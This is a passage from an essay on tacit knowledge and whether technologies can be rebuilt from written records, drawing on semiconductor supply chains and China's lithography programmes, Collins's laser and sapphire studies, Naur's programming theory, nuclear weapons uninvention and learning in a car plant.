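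The light-sensitive coating, called photoresist, comes from chemical companies, and several of the most important are Japanese. The supplier provides a certificate of purity and recommended baking temperatures but keeps the formula secret. The foundry tells the supplier how cleanly the lines came out. A foundry that has tuned its settings to one resist must redo much of that tuning if it changes suppliers, even if the new resist's data sheet lists the same properties. Part of what makes the resist work in that factory is in the foundry's settings, so neither firm has all the necessary knowledge.

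### Billions of links and a few bottlenecks

In *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (2023), Anton Pichler, Christian Diem and colleagues estimated that the world's production networks contain about 300 million firms and 13 billion supply links, which works out at about 43 suppliers per firm. These figures are extrapolations, because only some countries, including Belgium and Hungary, collect tax records that show which firm sells to which. The figures also count trading relationships, not kinds of know-how. Many of a typical firm's suppliers provide electricity, office space or stationery that it could easily buy elsewhere.

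Several steps in chipmaking have no such alternatives. ASML is the only maker of commercial EUV machines, and it depends on the German company Zeiss for their mirrors. ASML also has 98.7 percent of the market for the most advanced machines of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a layer of water between lens and wafer. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) cites that figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gigaphoton of Japan and Cymer, which ASML owns, dominate the market for DUV light sources.

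The supply of raw materials has a bottleneck too. Chipmakers grow crystals from molten silicon in quartz crucibles, and most of the quartz pure enough for the crucibles comes from two companies' mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Both companies stopped work after Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024.

In principle, a modular design lets a buyer replace one supplier with another that meets the same specification. If there is only one supplier, the buyer still has the specification, but nobody else can meet it. If Zeiss disappeared, ASML would soon be unable to build EUV machines, but foundries could keep making chips with their existing machines until these needed parts that only Zeiss could provide. The removal test therefore gives a mild result in the first month and a severe one some years later.

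### Firms that know more than they make

In a 2001 paper on why firms know more than they make, Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt argued that a firm that buys its modules from others needs to understand more than the interfaces. Their main example is aircraft engine makers, which buy control systems from specialists but still employ people who understand them. The technologies inside an engine advance at different speeds. When control systems changed from hydraulic and mechanical to digital electronic, an engine maker had to know enough about electronics to see what else in the engine would have to change.

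A systems integrator leaves detailed design and manufacture to its suppliers but keeps the overall concept and the ability to make the parts work together. Brusoni and Pavitt cite evidence that large firms in general have mastered more technologies than their products would suggest, and that many added technologies while cutting their product ranges.

Their own evidence comes from chemical plants, where a purely modular approach falls short even though a plant consists of many standard units, all made by specialist suppliers. From the mid-1980s chemical companies handed much of their engineering to outside contractors. But the same heat and material flow through the whole plant, and since the 1960s chemical engineers have described processes with equations that run across the individual units. Engineers also sometimes merge several functions into one unit, which requires them to understand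 how the units work inside.

The chemical companies that managed best kept their own experts on reactions, catalysts and separation. Those that did not became poor customers, unable to say what they needed or to step in when something went wrong. Projects that gave contractors full responsibility from the earliest stage performed worst on measures such as cost overruns and time to full production. Projects run entirely by the chemical companies were not outstanding either, because they had lost experienced staff. The best results came from joint teams that brought contractors in early and gave the lead to whoever had the relevant skill.

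These were comparisons between real projects, not an experiment. A company may hand everything to a contractor because it is already short of good engineers, and its project might have gone badly anyway. But a project that went badly for lack of engineers would still be evidence against the idea that a buyer can do without the knowledge.

Boeing's 787 airliner is the best-known case of an integrator outsourcing too much. According to a 2009 study by Christopher Tang and Joshua Zimmerman, Boeing outsourced about 70 percent of the plane's development and production, compared with 35 to 50 percent for the earlier 737. It wanted to cut development from six years to four. Boeing had often given suppliers finished drawings to build from, but for the 787 it left much more of the detailed design to around 50 main partners and expected them to manage their own suppliers.

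Some partners lacked the skills for this, and large sections reached Boeing's assembly plant unfinished, where mechanics had to do work they had not planned for. Boeing bought one partner's factory in South Carolina in 2009 to get control of the work. The first customer received its plane in September 2011, more than three years late. Jim Albaugh, who then ran Boeing's airliner business, said that year that recovering had cost much more than it would have cost to keep the key technologies closer to home.

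Outsourcing was only one cause of the 787's delays. The aircraft was also the first large airliner with a fuselage and wings mostly of carbon-fibre composite, fasteners were in short supply, and Boeing's machinists went on strike for eight weeks in 2008. Keeping the work inside one company does not always prevent delays either. Airbus delivered its A380 about two years late, partly because its German and French sites used different versions of the same design software and the wiring did not fit. Boeing's specific mistake was to make its partners responsible for integration as well as parts, with too few of its own people monitoring the work.

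### China's lithography machines as a rebuild test

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, and later controls covered some DUV machines too. China has since tried to build for itself an ability that only foreign firms had. This is a very large test of whether a technology can be rebuilt, but not a clean one, because the builders have more than one source of the knowledge. They have hired people who worked for ASML and have some of its older machines, but they do not have its suppliers.

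Chinese firms have done well with several kinds of chipmaking equipment other than lithography, which *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS that predates the latest machines, called "the most stubborn bottleneck". A lithography machine has tens of thousands of parts in about a dozen major groups, and until recently no Chinese company had the money and influence to bring their makers together. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, says that the Chinese electronics company Huawei now does this. In an interview reported by TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, Lin described Huawei's part in the deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography effort as project management, coordinating thousands of suppliers and customers.

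Huawei is acting as a systems integrator. American Affairs reports that other Chinese firms are wary of Huawei's growing power. It also reports that SMIC, China's leading foundry, has come under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced chips by using ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines beyond their intended limits, often with low yields.

#### The DUV machines

China began producing immersion DUV chipmaking machines, which have water under the lens, in 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identifies the main producer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. Aishengna took in teams from Yuliangsheng, a start-up, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.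 According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), it had delivered the first five by the end of July, and chip factories were testing them.

Reports from September give a higher figure and a different producer. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that Yuliangsheng plans to build 12 machines by the end of the year. SMIC and Huawei were testing its machines on simpler chips than the AI processors China ultimately wants to make with them. SMEE says its own machine is in the last stage of customer testing. Nobody has publicly explained how these companies' programmes are related, so adding the 5 to the 12 could count the same machines twice.

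These machines print patterns, but the factories that bought them still rely on ASML's for production. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), says it is very hard to make machines this complex run day and night for a year. A lithography machine that stops often or misaligns layers costs a factory more in ruined wafers than it saves. The bank UBS estimates that Chinese lithography is roughly where ASML was in 2004. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares a volume of five Chinese machines a year with 130 from ASML.

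In June 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that China would not have immersion DUV on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. News of the first machines came out a month later, and press reports treated the forecast as refuted. A handful of machines on trial does not refute it, because that is not commercial scale, but the forecast does look more pessimistic than it did.

Yuliangsheng's machines also depend on lenses from Zeiss, two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times*. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but people in the industry think the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. A Huawei-backed fund bought 37 percent of a Chinese lens maker, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, for about $15 million in 2023. The light source is the other weak point. Lin told the paper that building one is easy, but few can make one run steadily at high power.

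Even a fully Chinese machine would need photoresist, and Chinese suppliers have under 1 percent of the market for the type used in immersion machines, according to James (2026), *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. So far, then, China has rebuilt much of the integrator's know-how but less of what ASML's suppliers know.

#### The EUV prototype and its engineers

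China's EUV machine is still a prototype. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished it early that year and that it fills nearly an entire factory floor. It had produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing EUV lithography. Few people doubted this by then, and his statement does not establish how far the work has progressed.

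Former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired, built the prototype. The project gave them false names, but some recruits recognised old colleagues. Since 2019 China has offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses that start at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Reuters's anonymous sources said the machines would have been nearly impossible to copy without the veterans' close knowledge of them. The sources may have reasons to dramatise the project, but their account fits what Polanyi wrote about skills that pass from person to person.

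The best-documented recruit is Lin Nan. Asia Times reports that Lin worked as a scientist at ASML Research from October 2015 and left the Netherlands in April 2021. Reuters describes him as ASML's former head of light source technology. At a state institute in Shanghai, his team applied for eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. ASML makes EUV light by firing carbon dioxide lasers at drops of molten tin. Lin's team used solid-state lasers instead and, according to zhangxinyue (2025), turned 3.42 percent of the laser energy into usable light, more than half the figure for commercial machines. Engineers who change employers bring an ability to solve related problems that stolen drawings would not provide.

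The project is also creating new holders of this knowledge. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera over each desk films their hands. They get a bonus for each part they reassemble successfully. The graduates learn the skill by practice, and the films record movements that the original engineers probably never wrote down. It is unclear whether anyone could learn to assemble the parts from the films alone.

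The recruits have not solved the problem of the mirrors, and the prototype lags mainly because researchers have struggled to get optics like those from Zeiss. Engineers who spent their careers at ASML know what the mirrors have to do and how to mount them, but not how to make them, because Zeiss does that. This limits what they can bring to China. Researchers at an optics institute in Changchun managed to connect EUV light to the prototype's optical system, which still needs a lot of refinement. Secrecy may also be slowing the work, since integration depends on people who know what the different teams are doing, and Huawei's teams are not allowed to know about each other's work.

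Sceptics think the prototype deserves less attention than it got. Bits&Chips, a Dutch technology magazine, objected that hundreds of laboratories could generate EUV light if they tried, and that the light is useless without proper optics and masks. It also noted that nobody had described the stages that any such machine needs to move the wafer.

*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts in October 2026. ASML needed about 250 watts for its first mass-production machines. Langdao Silex says that 90 percent of the components are Chinese and that the light source will take three to five years to reach the market.

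Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that some announcements aim to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who now works as an analyst, is sure that the task is technically possible and thinks only the timing is uncertain. The Chinese engineers know that a working machine can be built, which ASML's engineers did not know when they started.

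ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines went on sale in 2019. People close to the Chinese project gave 2030 as the date for working chips from its prototype, but the machine would still need to become reliable enough for a factory.

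## What written instructions leave out

China's lithography project hired retired ASML engineers even though it already had some of the company's older machines to take apart. Its managers evidently thought the engineers had knowledge that the project could not get from the machines or any manuals that came with them. Researchers have studied this kind of knowledge since the early 1970s, and they still disagree about whether writing it down is impossible or merely tedious. The first careful study followed physicists who were trying to copy a laser.

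### Seven laboratories and a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Other groups had not got beyond about half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures the current tends to jump through the gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. The laboratory sent very short pulses of current across the tube, which gave a spark no time to form. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built a simple version could build another in a few days.

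For *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) interviewed members of the seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser in the summer of 1971, and later members of the North American laboratories they had learned from. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in Britain to check that he had missed nobody. Nobody he met had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one.

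People had to learn from someone who had built the laser. Collins twice heard of people who failed after learning from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Even after visiting the right laboratory, people often failed and had to telephone or go back. One British group outside the seven built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not work, and they gave up after failing to find out why.

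People who were open with each other could still fail to convey how precisely a laser's electrodes, which carry the current into the gas, had to be shaped. One laboratory gave visitors the equations for the electrodes' curve and left them with the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A British laboratory that tried to machine them could not overcome the difficulties, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

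Another problem was the length of a wire. Collins explains in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that a physicist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor, a heavy component that stores the charge, on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working. A physicist who had seen a working laser would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams normally leave out the length of the wires.

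Some early builders made the wire the right length without knowing that its length mattered, because they had copied the layout of a laser that worked. The philosopher Tim Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that this can hardly be tacit knowledge if nobody knew anything about the wire. He is probably right about the term, but the case should still worry anyone who hopes to rebuild a technology from records and interviews, because the builders could not have told an interviewer about a requirement that was preserved only in the equipment.

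Some of the failures had more ordinary causes. Universities competed for grants and hid things from each other. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for somebody else to do it. A later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings and lists of part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it still telephoned its authors first, and after the call switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite. Collins did not yet know whether that laser would work. He also acknowledged that he had picked a new field, where few people had learned the necessary skills in training, so it probably showed the effect more clearly than most fields would.

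### Sapphire, silk and grease

In the late 1990s Collins watched a skill pass between two laboratories. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes attempts to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings after someone sets it vibrating. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q, and wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Nobody in the West could get above about 50 million, and some there doubted the Russian figures.

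The method is easy to describe. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it vibrate, and uses a laser to measure how quickly the vibration fades. Friction in the thread or the clamp, or against the remaining air, makes it fade faster, so the crystal seems worse than it is. A careless experimenter therefore gets a low figure for the crystal's quality, and it is hard to get a high one by mistake.

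In 1998 a team from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow team spent three weeks on a crystal Checkhov had left behind, trying 20 ways of hanging it. When they wrote to him about their poor results, he checked his notebooks and told them the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had seen how carefully he worked. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a week's work they measured a Q of over 100 million. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result, so the Russians had not been relying on special crystals. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

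Much of what the Glasgow team learned from Checkhov was small habits. He accepted a poorer vacuum for all but the final measurements, which halved the pumping time and let him do more runs. He hung the crystal on a very short loop of fine Chinese silk, whereas the team had used longer suspensions of steel piano wire. He greased the silk by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The team adopted the ear method, found that some people's skin was too dry for it, and began writing notes such as "Fred-greased Russian thread" in the laboratory notebook. The team thought the most important lesson was patience. They had been tempted to accept a figure when several runs in a morning agreed, but Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed one.

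Some of this was already in print in a book by Braginsky and two colleagues, which had come out in English translation in 1985. It recommends a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, and one of its drawings shows a very short suspension. But a reader could easily take the drawing for a simplified sketch, and there are no words for exactly how much pork fat to use. Readers could not tell from the book which details mattered or how much trouble to take over them.

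Contact with Moscow was not strictly necessary to match the Russian results. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had done so independently, using tungsten wire. Other laboratories might also have succeeded if they had persisted, but they did not know how long to persist. Collins therefore suggested that scientists should publish how many months and failed runs an experiment took at first, and how many runs it still takes. This would take little effort to record and would help anyone who had to work without a teacher.

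### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

These studies did not settle whether the missing knowledge could have been written down. Collins answered this question in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) by sorting tacit knowledge according to why it is not written down.

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but has not been, perhaps because people are keeping it secret or do not realize that someone else needs to be told. The length of the wire in the laser became knowledge of this kind once a few builders had noticed that it mattered, since anyone who understands the point can write it down in a sentence.

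Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge that depends on the human body and brain, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Polanyi worked out that a rider who tips to one side should steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed and inversely proportional to the angle of tilt. Nobody can apply this rule fast enough to stay upright, but Collins thinks a robot with quicker reactions might. On his account, somatic knowledge can in principle be written down, though people still have to learn it by practice.

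Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living or working in one. A cyclist in traffic has to judge what drivers expect and which rules people actually follow, and this differs between cities. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to two reviewers of his book, uses the example of a master baker. Engineers can build a machine that does much of the baker's work, but someone still has to judge how much a loaf can vary and remain acceptable, which depends on what customers count as good bread. Collins says collective tacit knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", but allows that some genius may prove him wrong.

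Most real skills mix all three kinds, and Collins's critics have questioned two of the boundaries. Thornton objects to his treatment of somatic knowledge. A skilled typist slows down when consciously following rules about where the keys are, but Collins thinks this is only a fact about people, because a machine could type by explicit rules. Thornton replies that what a machine can do should not change what kind of knowledge the typist has. Thornton's view is more useful for the rebuild test, because survivors without robots could not use a formula that only a robot can follow.

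The sociologist Stephen Turner (2013) argues in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge* that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn from one another, which does not require any knowledge belonging to the group as a whole. If Turner is right, all know-how is in individual heads, including the baker's sense of what customers will accept. Either way, a person cannot learn it alone with a manual.

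### Programs and the people who wrote them

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that even a fully documented program does not contain what its programmers know. Programs should be the best case for written instructions, because the text includes everything the computer needs and anyone can copy it perfectly. Naur called the programmers' knowledge a "theory", a term he took from Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur thought building this theory was the real work of programming and the text was a by-product.

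His main case concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a particular computer. A team he calls group A wrote a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B arranged to get the program text with notes, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A.

Group B then worked out how to add the new features and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, group B made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and the documents discussed at length, and instead proposed patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. Group A's members saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Group B finished its compiler successfully, but other programmers later took it over with no help from group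 A. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made it useless.

In Naur's second case, a company sold a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring factories. Company programmers who had worked on it since its design found faults using the annotated code and their own knowledge, and could not imagine any further document that would help them. Customers' programmers had documentation and training but regularly got stuck on problems that those programmers could easily clear up.

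Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when they need to change it. He called it "strictly impossible" to recover that understanding from the documents alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and rewrite the program from scratch.

The evidence for this is thin. Invent with Python (2025), a programming site, points out that Naur's two cases are anecdotes and that he got some of his material from other people. Programmers do learn to maintain code after the people who wrote it have left. Naur would say that they have built a new theory, which may not match the old one, so his "impossible" is partly a matter of definition. A company that needs a working program may not care which theory its staff have. The compiler case is still useful, because group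 A had written the important things down and group B, which had every reason to read carefully, did not see how they applied, just as Ryle's chess pupil did not see how to apply maxims.

### Is it only a matter of cost?

Many economists think the word "tacit" makes an ordinary problem sound mysterious. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) argues that most of what people call tacit is merely unwritten, and that it stays unwritten because codifying it would cost more than anyone expects to gain. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, quotes their complaint that the term has become "unproductively amorphous". They also pointed out that experts who never open a manual may have learned their trade from one, so an observer who sees no document in use can wrongly conclude that there never was one.

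Suppose an engineer needs 100 hours to write up a procedure, and the document saves each later reader 60 hours. Writing it up loses 40 hours overall if there is one reader and saves 20 if there are two. Know-how that many people need therefore tends to get into textbooks, while know-how that one successor needs every 20 years tends to stay in somebody's head. A company also has no reason to count the survivors of a catastrophe among its readers, so it may document its work sensibly for its own purposes and still leave far too little for anyone to rebuild from.

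Good evidence supports the economists, including Meiji Japan's profitable use of translated technical books, and Collins has conceded much of their point. In 1974 he wrote that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to formulate. He now says that a lot of what the laser builders lacked was relational, and that there is "little in the way of 'cannot' about it". He was replying to his reviewers, but his argument also applies to the economists, because as long as relational knowledge stays unwritten, people can get it only through contact with someone who has it, just as if it were impossible to write down. He also makes an exception for collective knowledge, which he thinks more money would not get written down.

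The calculation also assumes that the writer knows what to write. A note that rough electrodes were good enough would have taken a minute to write and saved one laboratory six months, but the people who supplied the equations did not know this. In a new and difficult experiment almost anything might matter, so most of the cost of codification is the cost of the research needed to find out what does.

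Readers need knowledge of their own as well. Kimble reports an argument by Paul Duguid about codebooks, the background documents that explain what other documents mean. If every document needs a codebook, the codebook needs one too, and so on, unless a codebook could explain itself. In practice the chain stops at a reader who has the right training. Cowan and his colleagues are probably right that most individual items of unwritten knowledge could be written down, but a society that wrote them all down would still need trained people.

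### Could people forget how to make nuclear weapons?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" be uninvented if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one. People often say this is impossible because the knowledge will always exist, but the paper argues that a country that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it. It also suggests that a ban on nuclear tests could cause some of the same loss even without disarmament.

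*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarised the evidence for newspaper readers. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, expected the bomb to be easy to design once they had the fissile material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought its task would be too simple. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

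In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of the American atomic bomb design. The Soviet programme tried to copy it, with excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain also tried to copy it, with scientists who had worked on the original, but took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a noticeably different design.

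MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and at Lawrence Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but insisted that these could not replace human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast as people retired. Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* (2013), adds that the laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer. There were only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War.

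Those figures give a rough idea of how quickly the knowledge could be lost. If designers join at 30, learn from experienced colleagues for ten years and retire at 65, the youngest trainee would retire 35 years after recruitment stopped. Because new recruits need ten years beside a teacher, recruitment would have to restart within 25 years, and by then very few teachers would be left. This generously assumes that people keep their judgement with little chance to use it. Uninvention would therefore take decades, and for most of that time a government could reverse it by hiring a few young physicists.

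The historical comparisons are weak evidence. The Soviet Union had to build a whole nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, and MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves say that producing the material took a massive effort. Nobody can tell how much of the four years went on making up for missing skill and how much on construction. Dennis's example of Livermore is hard to interpret for a different reason. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, in the same country, and their first two tests in the early 1950s failed badly, but they were deliberately trying new designs and materials rather than copying old ones. The most telling fact is that the Soviet Union and Britain both succeeded, although each took longer than the Americans had. Later programmes also started out knowing that such a weapon could work, which the Manhattan Project did not.

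MacKenzie and Spinardi allowed for some of this. They expected textbook physics to survive anything short of a social catastrophe, and said their research did not rule out a crude device, built fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts. This considerably weakens the hope that forgetting how to build nuclear weapons will make the world safe. Their argument is strongest for advanced designs, which depend on the judgement of a few dozen people.

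Events after 1995 tested the part of the argument about test bans. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, but it kept its laboratories open and paid them to maintain the existing weapons. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke described in 2012 how the laboratories moved the basis of their expertise from full tests to computer simulation and smaller experiments. Designers went on training successors, but in a changed body of skills, and it is less clear whether those skills would be enough to design a new weapon. The weapons complex did lose the ability to make at least one material, Fogbank, and had to relearn how.

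Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". A programme without it fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer. He thinks the delay is useful because it gives diplomats time to act. The laser and sapphire cases fit this conclusion, since people without a teacher lost months or years but the task was possible. Nick Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) likewise treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last. He argues that a country also has to break up the materials, institutions and political meanings that hold a weapons complex together.

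How much skill a newcomer needs also changes over time. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often failed unless they could get hold of a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, despite the papers his group had published. Companies can now buy a sophisticated accelerator ready-made. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, changed in the same way. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, and now laboratories buy a machine for it. Collins describes the same change in experiments that end up as "turnkey" equipment. The know-how moves from people into machines and the firms that make them, so far more people can use the technique, though not nearly as many could get it working again without the machine.

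## What firms and other institutions know

A laboratory that buys a machine for copying DNA can do without a technician with exceptional manual skill, but it then depends on the company that builds the machine. Probably nobody at that company could build one alone, so part of the know-how must lie in how its employees work together.

### Routines and the memory of a group

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that a firm stores most of its working knowledge in routines, its regular ways of doing things. Each member has to know one job and recognise the signals that call for it. Suppose a customer orders a replacement pump. A clerk finds the right drawing, a planner books time on a lathe, a machinist cuts the shaft and an inspector measures it. The planner could not cut the shaft, and the machinist does not know why the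 job went to that lathe. Each starts when the previous person's work arrives, so the firm can produce the pump although nobody in it could describe the whole process in detail.

Nelson and Winter wrote that organisations remember by doing. A firm's members stay in practice at a routine they use every day, but lose their skill at one that is only written down. Nelson and Winter also saw a routine as a truce. A planner and a machinist, for example, have settled, perhaps after some arguments, how long a shaft should take to make and who may interrupt whom. A new firm with the same drawings and lathes would have to settle these matters for itself.

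A routine can continue after everyone who started it has left, provided they do not all leave together. If a tenth of a firm's employees leave each year at random, only about one in eight of the original staff remain after 20 years, but each newcomer learns the work from people already doing it. If the whole staff left in one week, the firm would keep its drawings and lathes but lose the routine.

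Stephen Turner, a sociologist who doubts that groups have any knowledge of their own, could accept all of this. The pump firm's know-how might be only the habits of a clerk, a planner, a machinist and an inspector. But those habits fit together, so the four would get less done if each worked at a different firm.

Members of a group also need to know whom to ask. In the 1980s the American psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory for the way people who live or work together remember different things and know roughly what the others remember. If only one person in a firm of 100 can fix a certain fault, a colleague who asked at random would have to try about 50 people on average, while one who knew the firm well could go directly to the right person.

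Wegner and two colleagues tested the idea on dating couples in 1991. Couples remembered more between them than pairs of strangers did, presumably because each partner left some topics to the other. But couples did worse than strangers when the experimenters told each person which topics to remember, apparently because the new division of labour clashed with the one they already had.

Other psychologists, among them Linda Argote, taught students to assemble radios. Groups of three that had trained together made fewer mistakes a week later than groups whose members had trained separately. In another experiment, students who trained in one group and then worked in another lost this advantage, even though they still knew how to assemble a radio. These short experiments with simple tasks show that the effect exists but not how large it is in a firm.

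Some of what a firm learns ends up in its equipment. If workers keep dropping a bolt, the firm can fit a tray beside the line, and later workers benefit without knowing why it is there. A firm can also record faults automatically, which gives its managers more detail about the work than anyone could remember.

### A car plant's first year

Economists have long known that factories improve with practice. The Horndal steelworks in Sweden raised its output per worker-hour by about 2 percent a year for 15 years without new investment, a total gain of about a third. It was less clear where the knowledge behind such gains was held. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied this question using the records of a car assembly plant that made nearly 200,000 cars in one production year. The carmaker, which they do not name, had just redesigned the car,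 rearranged the line and made teams jointly responsible for groups of tasks, so the plant had a lot to learn.

The plant's software tracked each car through several hundred operations and recorded what went wrong. It could read, for example, how much torque a wrench had applied to a bolt. When production began in August, the average car had about 70 defects on the assembly line. The average fell to about 20 eight weeks later and about 10 by the end of the year. Inspectors who examined 15 to 20 finished cars a day also found far fewer faults, so workers had not simply stopped reporting them.

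The decline follows a power law, S = A × E^β, where S is the number of defects per car, E is the number of cars the plant has built so far and A is a constant. Levitt and colleagues estimated β at about −0.3. Since 10^(−0.3) is almost exactly one half, defects halve with each tenfold rise in cumulative output. Cumulative output rose a hundredfold in the first eight weeks, which should have halved defects twice, from 70 to about 18, close to the recorded figure. Practice seems to have mattered more than time, because defects did not fall further with time once the economists had allowed for the number of cars built.

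Seven weeks after the first shift started, the plant added a second, whose workers had spent one week watching the first. The second shift had fewer defects than the first from the beginning, and on average 5 to 10 percent fewer over the year. If all the lessons had been in the heads of the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started with many more defects.

Syverson explained to Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches, how this could happen. Each team looked after five consecutive operations and wrote any problems on a whiteboard. About every two weeks, managers and workers decided together what to change, such as the position of the tools or the order of operations. The second shift therefore took over a line the first shift had already helped to improve.

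The pattern of defects also suggests that the process mattered more than who was working on it. About 90 percent of the early defects occurred at a fifth of the stations, and stations with many defects on one shift tended to have many on the other. Bad batches of parts could explain some of this. Keeping absences at the level of the plant's better weeks would have cut defects by only about 1 percent.

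Picker (2012), in *Learning by Doing*, a summary of the study, concludes that much of what the plant learned soon became part of its equipment or organisation. Without the workers, who noticed the problems and wrote them on the whiteboards, the managers would have had much less to build into the line.

The first shift's workers also stayed throughout the study, as did the plant's managers and presumably its engineers. For three weeks, while the second shift built up its output, the first shift's defects ran about 15 percent higher than expected, perhaps because the people who had been solving its problems were busy helping the newcomers. So the study tested whether new workers could join a running plant, which is easier than restarting one after everyone has left. The absence figures have the same limit, because team members rotated through one another's tasks and could cover for a missing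 colleague.

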